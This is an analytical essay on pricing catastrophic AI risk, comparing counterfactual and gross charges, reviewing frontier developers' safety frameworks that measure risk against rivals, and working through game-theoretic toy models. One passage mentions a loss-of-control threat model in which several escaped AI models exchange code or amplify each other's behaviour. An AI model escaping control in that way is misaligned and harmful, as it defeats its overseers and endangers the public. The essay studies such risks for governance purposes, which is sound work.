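# Charging AI developers for the risk they add when each one's baseline is its rivals' conduct

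## What does it mean to charge a developer only for the risk it adds?

A counterfactual charge on AI risk bills an AI developer only for the difference its own conduct makes to the chance of a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as high-impact, irreversible damage, such as loss of control over AI systems or the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The paper also gives the usual economic case for pricing such risk. Frontier AI companies keep the gains from a new system while the possible losses fall on everybody, so they don't take those losses into account when deciding whether to scale up or release a system. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax makes them do so. Ideally, its rate equals the cost that one more unit of the harmful activity imposes on other people.

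A regulator could build such a tax in two ways. A gross charge falls on all the risk that a developer's conduct carries, whatever other developers do. A counterfactual charge falls only on the gap between the actual risk and the risk in some stated alternative, the baseline:

charge = rate × (actual total risk − baseline risk)

The rate is an amount of money per unit of risk, such as a percentage point of probability. A regulator could use either charge to meet a risk budget, which is a ceiling on the catastrophic risk that all developers together may create. It would raise the rate until the total risk fell below the ceiling.

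AI developers call the bracketed term in the formula marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Several developers' published safety policies already contain clauses that use a competitor's model as the baseline.

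The counterfactual version is attractive because it accounts for whether a developer is replaceable. If a developer closed down and another company released the same system in the same month with the same safeguards, the closure would not have reduced risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose parameters anyone can download. It treats the net added risk as minimal when a model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Under a gross charge, the developer would still pay for all of that model's risk.

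*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this reasoning by comparing AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that discovering a second, equally careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. This moral point is hard to dispute, but it weakens the case for a counterfactual charge less than it seems to. Two independent risks of 1% barely overlap, so each laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points of risk and would pay for nearly all of the danger it creates. The charge would be much lower only if the risks overlapped heavily.

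### Three developers and one catastrophe

In a small model of heavy overlap from a comment under the same post, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, because a safe one would keep later unsafe ones from arising. There is a 90% chance that the first one is unsafe.

The chance that nobody builds the system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance that somebody builds it is therefore 99.2%, and 90% of that gives a total risk of 89.28%. Without one of the developers, and with the other two unchanged, the chance that somebody builds the system falls to 96% and the total risk falls to 86.4%. That developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points of risk.

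The three are alike, so the counterfactual charge bills each of them for 2.88 points and all of them together for 8.64. The remaining 80.64 points, about nine tenths of the danger, appear on nobody's bill. Most of the risk, as the commenter pointed out, arrives with the first developer, who takes it from zero to 72%. A gross charge errs in the opposite direction. Each developer on its own would carry a risk of 72%, so the three would pay for 216 points of a risk that cannot exceed 100. (The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every possible order of arrival, would bill each for 29.76 points and so cover the total exactly.)

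How much of the risk goes uncharged depends on the size of the developers' risks and how closely they are linked. In reply to the comment, the post's author conceded that simply dividing the total among developers works better when the risk is small. According to a footnote to the post, the developers' risks are correlated because they all use similar technology. If the three developers in the model always succeed or fail together, the total risk is 72% whether there are three, two or one of them, so each owes nothing.

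Williams and colleagues give an example of this pattern from an older industry. A worker passes through five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator could correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant is liable only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct. A counterfactual charge uses the but-for test to set what a developer pays. It can correctly price the effect of one developer's exit, but the sum of the charges gives almost no idea whether the total risk is tolerable.

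The formula can also produce a negative charge. Suppose the third developer's system would be unsafe only half the time, the other two remain at 90%, and all three are equally likely to be first. The total risk is then about 76.1%, compared with 86.4% without the third developer, so the formula gives that developer a credit of roughly 10.3 points. According to another comment under the post, the real reason people build such systems is that they believe their own contribution improves the odds. A gross charge would give them no credit for this even if they were right.

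### Rivals that carry on and rivals that respond

The 86.4% figure assumes that the two remaining developers carry on unchanged, which makes it a fixed-rival baseline. Under a responding-rival baseline, they react to the other developer's departure, and it is not obvious whether they would take more risk or less. According to the footnote in *marginal risk is bs*, more developers mean fiercer competition, which might encourage risk-taking. In that case, one developer's departure should make the others more cautious. But they could just as easily take over its customers and investors and move faster. The following figures use the same model with invented responses.

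| Each remaining developer's chance of building the system | Total risk without the third developer | Risk the third developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 80% (fixed rivals) | 86.40% | 2.88 points |
| falls to 70% | 81.90% | 7.38 points |
| rises to 90% | 89.10% | 0.18 points |
| rises to 95% | 89.78% | −0.50 points |

The third developer's conduct is the same in every row, but its bill more than doubles, nearly vanishes or becomes a small credit depending on a guess about what two other companies would do in a world nobody will ever observe. With the fixed-rival baseline, the regulator doesn't have to make that guess, because it can examine the rivals' actual conduct. But that baseline is less accurate than the other for measuring the difference a developer makes, because part of that difference comes from the developer's effect on its rivals' conduct.

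For some risks, a regulator can avoid comparing a developer with its rivals by using a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without large language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, then works out how much the models add. It also notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Without AI there is no AI system to lose control of, so all of that risk counts as added, and every developer contributes to it. To charge one developer separately, a regulator needs a baseline that still includes the other developers.

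### Three circles

In the model, the commenter took the rivals' 80% as a fixed input. That causes problems when the number depends on the baseline or the charge, which can happen in three ways.

The wording of the rule makes the definition circular, even if no money changes hands. Suppose that each developer's baseline is whatever its rivals would do, given their own baselines. My baseline is then what you would do, which depends on your baseline, which is what I would do. The two definitions are like dictionary entries that refer to each other.

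Even when every definition is clear, behaviour can become circular, because conduct responds to charges and charges depend on conduct. In the model, the risk a developer adds is 0.9 × 0.8 × the chance that neither rival builds the system. This is 2.88 percentage points if each rival has an 80% chance of building it, and 18 points if each has a 50% chance. A developer's charge is therefore lower when its rivals are more reckless. The lower charge gives it less reason to hold back, and if it takes more risk, its rivals' charges fall in turn.

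The regulator faces a circular problem when it sets the rate. To keep the total within the risk budget, it has to work out what each developer would owe at a given rate, which requires knowing the baselines. But if a baseline describes how rivals would act if they too paid the charge, it depends on the rate the regulator is trying to set.

Two shops on one street illustrate the terms economists use for such situations. The baker loses customers if she closes before the grocer and pays idle staff if she closes after him. Her best response, the choice that serves her best given what he does, is therefore to close when he does, and his is to close when she does. If both close at six, neither has a reason to change. This pair of closing times is an equilibrium because each is a best response to the other. It is also a fixed point, meaning a set of values that a rule returns unchanged. The rule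 here replaces each shop's closing time with its best response to the other's. It leaves "six and six" unchanged but turns "baker at six, grocer at eight" into "baker at eight, grocer at six".

Both shops closing at eight is also an equilibrium, and the two rules give no reason to prefer either hour. If the grocer wanted to close an hour after the baker, while the baker still wanted to match him, no pair of hours would satisfy them both. Charges that refer to one another can likewise have one solution, several or none. A solution in the circle of behaviour is an equilibrium because the developers are choosing, whereas a solution in the circle of definition is only a fixed point, a set of mutually consistent baselines that developers might or might not choose to act on.

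### Shared limits and existing levies

Dividing a ceiling on catastrophic risk among AI developers still seems to be only an idea. Most work on limits considers each company separately. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reported that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds in high-stakes decisions, and that any thresholds they had set were based on what a model can do. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that these capability thresholds were still the most common kind. They contrast them with the limits in older industries, which are stated as probabilities. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and US aviation allows, per billion flight-hours, one failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

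Even these limits apply per plant and per hour of flight, so they don't set a budget for the total risk, which grows with the number of plants and flights. For AI, the total could grow quickly. *marginal risk is bs* calculates that if ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, together they add ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk as more models come out every year.

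*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a joint limit. It calls for common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it measures expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it, which is the bracketed term in the counterfactual formula with a baseline that no rival can change. However, the thresholds set minimum precautions for each company and do not cap the total risk from all of them. The phrase "risk budget" does occur in the technical literature, but *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) uses it for limits on the datasets, hardware and models inside a single AI system.

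Measuring risk would be an obstacle to any of these schemes. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which collected expert opinion, reports that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A counterfactual charge magnifies errors in risk estimates. The 2.88 points in the model are the difference between two numbers close to 90, so an error of one point in either changes the charge by about a third. Williams and colleagues hold that marginal risk is in general easier to measure than absolute risk. That is plausible when an evaluator compares two models, but much less so when the comparison is with a world without the developer.

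No jurisdiction appears to charge developers for the catastrophic risk they add. The evidence is mainly Faivre and Cen's survey of AI taxes, which does not rule out a fee with a similar effect somewhere in an AI safety statute. They report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and they list federal proposals for a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock and for a fund that technology firms would pay into. They write that catastrophic risk remains unpriced in companies' decisions. They consider taxing excess profits to address the dangers of very large models, but concede that such taxes would not price any particular harm at the margin. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on the amount of computation each company uses. A regulator can measure all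 three from a company's own records, without knowing what its rivals did or would have done, so a tax on them needs no baseline.

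## Do AI developers take their rivals' conduct as the baseline?

Several AI developers already judge their own safeguards by what their rivals do. They explain how in their safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, counted thirteen such frameworks in October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

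Under some of these six frameworks, a rival's carelessness can be a reason for a developer to weaken safeguards it would otherwise require. Under others, whether a developer's model counts as dangerous depends partly on a rival's model.

### Permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI has the most detailed clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat without precedent. A section on marginal risk covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this would raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce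 it. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on these conditions:

- It judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back up that claim.

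The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI does not discuss what would happen if every developer promised to keep its safeguards more protective than every other developer's.

When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair inference, but it leaves out the conditions. The framework also commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it is unclear whether the marginal-risk clause could override that commitment.

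OpenAI's routine deployment review may matter more in practice than its marginal-risk clause. Before OpenAI deploys a model that has crossed a threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. One of the four things it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, which it estimates from their models' capabilities and any public evidence of their safeguards. Rivals' conduct can therefore influence an ordinary deployment decision without anyone invoking the marginal-risk clause or having to meet its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders might still learn that the comparison played a part.

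Google DeepMind has narrowed its wording. Its first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Williams and colleagues found that it had removed this line by September 2025. The September version still includes the view that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, but that view concerns what the safeguards achieve, not whether Google DeepMind will adopt them.

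The revision kept one conditional rule, which lets Google DeepMind adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This is easier to defend than a general right to match a rival, because guarding a model against thieves achieves little if they can already download an equivalent one. Similarly, according to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare themselves with openly available models when they assess security risks, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safety risks.

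### Rivals in the definition of danger

Meta's February 2025 framework takes rivals into account at an earlier stage. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test from the asbestos example, applied before anyone is harmed.

Suppose Meta and a competitor each have a model that could guide the same attack. The attack could happen without Meta's model by using the competitor's, and vice versa, so neither model is critical on a literal reading of Meta's test, although either would be if the other did not exist. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test, and the company may well read it less literally.

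Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, including models that anyone can download. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and existing tools, and gives internet search as its example. Amazon is the weakest of Williams and colleagues' six cases because they infer that these tools might include other companies' models.

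In these three frameworks, a safeguard can fall away without anyone deciding to lower it. OpenAI would have to confirm what its rival had done and announce its response. Under Microsoft's test, the release of a better open model by somebody else reduces the measured uplift of Microsoft's next model, even if that model's capabilities are exactly what they would have been. The company may then never reach the point at which it has to consider stricter safeguards. (A baseline tied to a particular year does not shift in this way. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic mentions the best models of 2023.)

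Other industries provide little precedent for taking rivals' conduct as the baseline. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that compares a new system with the existing state of the art, but it requires the new system to be at least as safe. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they found is in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several others already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are regulated much more strictly than AI developers.

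### Anthropic's path from an emergency clause to Appendix A

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach dangerous capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a case in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and in which AI would help with defence. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

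Version 2, from October 2024, replaced this with a much broader exception in a footnote. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and its actions therefore posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote was still there in May 2025. In effect, the trigger had changed from an imminent catastrophe to a rival's weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's duty to consult the authorities had become a promise to lobby them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to remain more careful than the rival.

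Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic begins with less demanding safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Some of the plans do not depend on what rivals do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and measures against theft. For models that could automate AI research, it plans ambitious security projects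 and comprehensive logs of its own development work. But security that would keep even the best-equipped states from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations.

Anthropic put its remaining promises about competitors in Appendix A. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, lists three.

| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
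| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such a model, or soon to have one, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay as needed |
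| General upleveling | It has "strong evidence" of a competitor's safeguard that is "a significant improvement on reduction of our prioritized risks" and that it could adopt "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Until one of these conditions is met, only the promise about upleveling has any effect.

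The promises to delay also leave a large gap. Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and that one of the competitors has poor safety measures. Anthropic would not be alone in the lead, and it could not show that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise would apply. It would still have its unconditional plans, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Under the current policy, it would also "strongly consider" a pause even in cases that the appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent and much weaker than the 2023 commitment.

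Marginal risk is still part of Anthropic's policy, but it now comes up in the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but partly justifies continuing by comparing itself with others, it must disclose what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how this influenced its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

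Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds relatively little to the total. Readers should then learn both the absolute risk, which a gross charge would bill, and the added risk, which a counterfactual charge would bill. However, Anthropic measures the added risk against a fixed-rival baseline, since it treats the risk from other systems as "unavoidably posed".

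### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while others raced ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the three-developer model, a developer's departure also raised the total risk when its system was safer than the others'. If Anthropic is right about its own place in the industry, keeping a promise to pause alone could make the world more dangerous.

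Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy, doubts that a pause would alarm governments and other companies into acting. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says the main obstacle is a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this zone to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused in the middle of it would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

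He also argues that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Most people took the policy to require protection against attacks by states at that point, which Karnofsky considered impossible in the time available unless the company stopped or drastically limited its work, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging. He reports enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgments. Karnofsky has a stake in the decision, but his account is also an admission against his employer's interest, and any company under such a rule would have the same incentive.

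Karnofsky says the idea included an exception for when rivals are careless from the start. He helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop it in 2023, and METR's first post about it suggested that developers could reserve a right to continue if others' conduct was unacceptably dangerous and they had tried every other way to prevent it. Developers who did so would have to tell their employees, their board and the authorities that their own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that using such a clause would alarm nobody and would only teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments when they became inconvenient, so he preferred to revise the policy openly beforehand.

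His argument is less convincing about how rivals would respond. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated, because some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. But any player in a prisoner's dilemma would see the other's restraint that way. To show that the race is different, he would need to show that these companies would refuse even a joint pause that bound everybody. He may believe this, since he says he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, but he gives no evidence for it in the post and names no companies. This view also fits poorly with the policy he defends, which Anthropic presents as an answer to a collective action problem.

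Even if he is right about a pause by one company alone, it does not follow that the promises in Appendix A had to be so narrow. Every developer can also use the same argument, treating the risk from the others as unavoidable while they treat its risk the same way.

### When does matching a careless rival leave the risk unchanged?

Williams and colleagues (2025) accept that there is some sense in scaling back a costly safeguard when a similar model without it is already on the market. But they object that a developer would need to know a great deal to be confident that scaling back is reasonable.

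A developer would first have to establish that its rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Developers find this difficult even with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, which helps, but the frameworks contain no procedure for doing so.

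The developer must also find out whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot always detect them by using the model. Different techniques may also protect equally well. A developer that overestimates what the rival's model can do, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, gains a reason to spend less on its own. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

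Finally, the developer must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. No framework specifies how large an increase would be meaningful, and the threshold depends on the type of risk.

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions, which they apply to two models with equal capabilities:

- **Awareness.** People with bad intentions must know about the rival's less protected model. They might not, and might turn to a better-known one instead.
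- **Low switching costs.** They must be able to change to the rival's model easily. This is probably true in most cases, but running an openly available model on one's own computers can be much harder than using a commercial service.
- **No complementarity.** Using both models together must not help them more than using one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker could use each for what it does best.

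Accidents are different because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies have ten million users each. The careless company's chatbot seriously harms two users in every million, and the careful company's harms one, so together they harm 30 people. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival, the total rises to 40, although its product is no worse than one already on sale. If it stays slightly more protective, at 1.9 per million, the total is still 39. It would then meet OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than the rival, even though total harm had risen by 30%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition is the hardest to check.

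For loss of control, Williams and colleagues think the total is even less likely to stay the same. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of a disaster, a second could double that chance, and several escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's behaviour. The doubling assumes that the two risks are largely independent, as with the two careless laboratories. If they overlap as much as in the three-developer model, one more risky model adds very little. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so a developer that wanted to relax its safeguards could choose the one that suited it.

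Williams and colleagues add that the approach could erode safety standards even if every assessment were accurate. One company that abandons a safeguard can lead the others to follow, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. Small increases in risk at many companies could also add up unnoticed. A company that recognises a danger and later weakens its protection may also find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

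### A second look at version 3

Two of the same researchers, Williams and Freund, at first reacted negatively to version 3 of Anthropic's policy but later viewed it more favourably. In their account, Anthropic had three options if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It could keep its promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could nominally keep the promise but use the footnote's exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option and regard the collective action problem as real.

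Williams and Freund also welcome the upleveling promise because it creates an expectation that Anthropic should match better safeguards at other companies, which could encourage a race to the top. They note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

Williams and Freund still have substantial concerns. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk while defending deployment will not have the same effect. They give this less weight than other critics do because they already thought a pause was unlikely. They are also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. Other companies may cite the new policy when they weaken their own commitments, without publishing similar reports.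 And if Anthropic believes that only collective action can keep the risk low, Williams and Freund think it should do more to obtain strong regulation.

Their two analyses are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Version 3 removed the exception in the old footnote, which was the type of clause they had criticised in 2025. But Anthropic did this by giving up most of the high standard that the exception applied to, so it had less need for an exception.

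### The position in autumn 2026

Anthropic's version 3.4 contains the conditions in the table. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It applied the framework's thresholds again in August, when it disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

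No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. The evidence that Anthropic hasn't is fairly good, since Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 as though the company had never used its exception, and its July policy still says that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race on "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, and in August it wrote about strengthening them. The lack of an announcement from Meta, Microsoft or Amazon is very weak evidence, because comparing their models with others already available could keep them below a threshold, and the companies would then have nothing to announce.

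The events of the summer also count somewhat against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A short pause after a security incident is a much smaller step than he had in mind, but OpenAI took it without an agreement that its rivals would do the same.

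In September, developers began to cite each other's conduct as a reason to promise more. According to the news agency ANI (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to working with embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. This resembles the upleveling promise in Appendix A, because one company's precaution becomes a reason for another to adopt it. Anthropic made its pledge without waiting for anyone else, so OpenAI has a definite standard to match and the promises are not yet circular. If each company had promised only to do what the other did, both could have kept their promises without admitting any evaluators.

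## When do baselines that refer to each other have exactly one solution?

If two developers each promise to copy the other's level of caution, any level they share satisfies both promises. But many rules that refer to a rival's conduct lead to a single, predictable outcome, as a small model with invented numbers can show.

Two AI developers each choose a level of risk, r, and the total risk is the sum of the two. Up to a point, more risk benefits a developer, because it can release systems sooner and spend less on safeguards. The benefit is

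a·r − r²/2

where a is larger for a developer that gains more from taking risks. An extra unit of risk is worth a − r, so its value falls as the developer takes more risk and reaches zero at r = a. For the cautious developer a is 4, and for the bold developer it is 10. Without a charge they choose risk levels of 4 and 10, and the total is 14.

Suppose a regulator now charges each developer 1 for every unit by which its risk exceeds its rival's, and credits it 1 for every unit by which it falls short. Each developer's baseline is then the total risk there would be if it behaved as its rival does. The charges are circular, because each developer's baseline depends on the other's choice, but this doesn't affect what either developer does. One more unit of risk costs a developer exactly 1 whatever its rival does, so neither has to predict the other's choice. Each adds risk until an extra unit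 is worth only 1 to it, which happens at 3 for the cautious developer and at 9 for the bold one.

A gross charge of 1 per unit would lead to the same conduct, since an extra unit would also cost 1. The baseline affects the total a developer pays but not the cost of an extra unit, because a developer cannot move its own baseline.

The payments are very different, though. Under the gross charge, the developers pay 3 and 9. Under the relative charge, the bold developer pays 6 and the cautious one receives 6. This could affect which companies stay in business, because a developer that would otherwise lose money might survive on credits for being less dangerous than its rival.

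### Charges that always cancel out

The two payments necessarily add up to zero. The same is true for any number of developers if the regulator measures each one's excess over the average of the others.

Suppose n developers have a total risk of S, and the baseline for a developer with risk r is the average risk of its rivals, (S − r)/(n − 1). Each developer's risk appears in the baselines of its n − 1 rivals with weight 1/(n − 1), so the baselines add up to S. The excesses, which are the developers' risks minus their baselines, therefore add up to S − S = 0.

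For example, with three developers at 2, 5 and 8, the baselines are 6.5, 5 and 3.5, and the excesses are −4.5, 0 and 4.5. If all three became ten units more dangerous, every baseline would rise by ten and no bill would change.

The bills always net to zero, however large the danger is, so they cannot show whether the industry is within a shared risk budget. By comparison, counterfactual charges covered about a tenth of the danger in the three-developer model of overlapping risks.

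A regulator could still use the relative charge to meet a risk budget. In the two-developer model, a rate of t reduces total risk to 14 − 2t, so a rate of 2 would meet a budget of 10. But the regulator would have to measure the total separately, because it could not calculate it from the payments. It would also have to ensure that the developers chose their risk levels independently. If they coordinated, the charge would cost them nothing as a pair, and they could return to risk levels of 4 and 10.

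With other ways of choosing the baseline, the excesses no longer sum to zero, but the problem remains because the sum still doesn't change if every developer becomes more dangerous by the same amount. If the three developers at 2, 5 and 8 were each compared with their riskiest rival, the excesses would be −6, −3 and 3, and the regulator would pay out more than it collected. If they were compared with their safest rival, the excesses would be −3, 3 and 6.

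The regulator could also refuse to pay credits. The cautious developer would then owe nothing as long as its risk stayed below its rival's, so it would let its risk return to 4. The bold developer would still cut its risk to 9. The total would be 13 instead of 12, because the credit was the cautious developer's only reason to cut its risk below 4.

### Penalties on the gap

The result changes if the charge rises faster than the gap between the two developers' risks. Suppose each developer pays half the square of that gap. An extra unit of risk then costs the bold developer more the further its risk is above its rival's. An extra unit reduces the cautious developer's charge because it narrows the gap.

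The best responses now depend on the rival:

cautious developer: r₁ = 2 + ½·r₂

bold developer: r₂ = 5 + ½·r₁

Only one pair satisfies both equations. The cautious developer chooses 6, the bold one chooses 8, and the total is 14 again.

| Charge | Cautious developer's risk | Bold developer's risk | Total risk | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0 and 0 |
| Gross, 1 per unit | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 and 9 |
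| Excess over the rival, 1 per unit | 3 | 9 | 12 | −6 and 6 |
| Half the squared gap | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 and 2 |

The squared penalty closes two thirds of the gap between the developers but doesn't reduce the total danger, because it lowers the bold developer's risk by exactly as much as it raises the cautious one's. A stronger penalty would bring them closer to 7 and 7, but the total would stay at 14. The cautious developer also has to pay 2, even though it is the safer of the two and the charge made it more dangerous.

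The total stays the same only because both developers lose equally by moving a given distance from the risk level they prefer. Suppose the value of extra risk fell twice as fast for the bold developer, so that it still preferred 10 but lost more by moving away from it. The penalty would then lead to risk levels of 6.4 and 8.8, and the total would rise to 15.2. A regulator that used the penalty to make developers more alike could therefore increase the total risk.

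A one-sided penalty avoids this. If only the riskier developer pays, it falls to 7 and the cautious one stays at 4, for a total of 11. The problem depends on whether the rule ever rewards a developer for moving towards a more dangerous rival.

### How strongly one developer follows the other

The two best responses above are an example of a more general pair of rules:

r₁ = c₁ + k·r₂

r₂ = c₂ + k·r₁

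Here c₁ and c₂ are the parts of each developer's conduct that do not depend on its rival. The number k describes how strongly a developer follows its rival: if the rival adds one unit of risk, the developer adds k units. The linear charge has a k of 0 and the squared penalty has a k of ½. Putting one rule into the other gives

r₁ = (c₁ + k·c₂) / (1 − k²)

and the same expression with c₁ and c₂ exchanged for r₂. If k lies between −1 and 1, there is exactly one solution, and the developers will reach it by repeatedly adjusting to each other.

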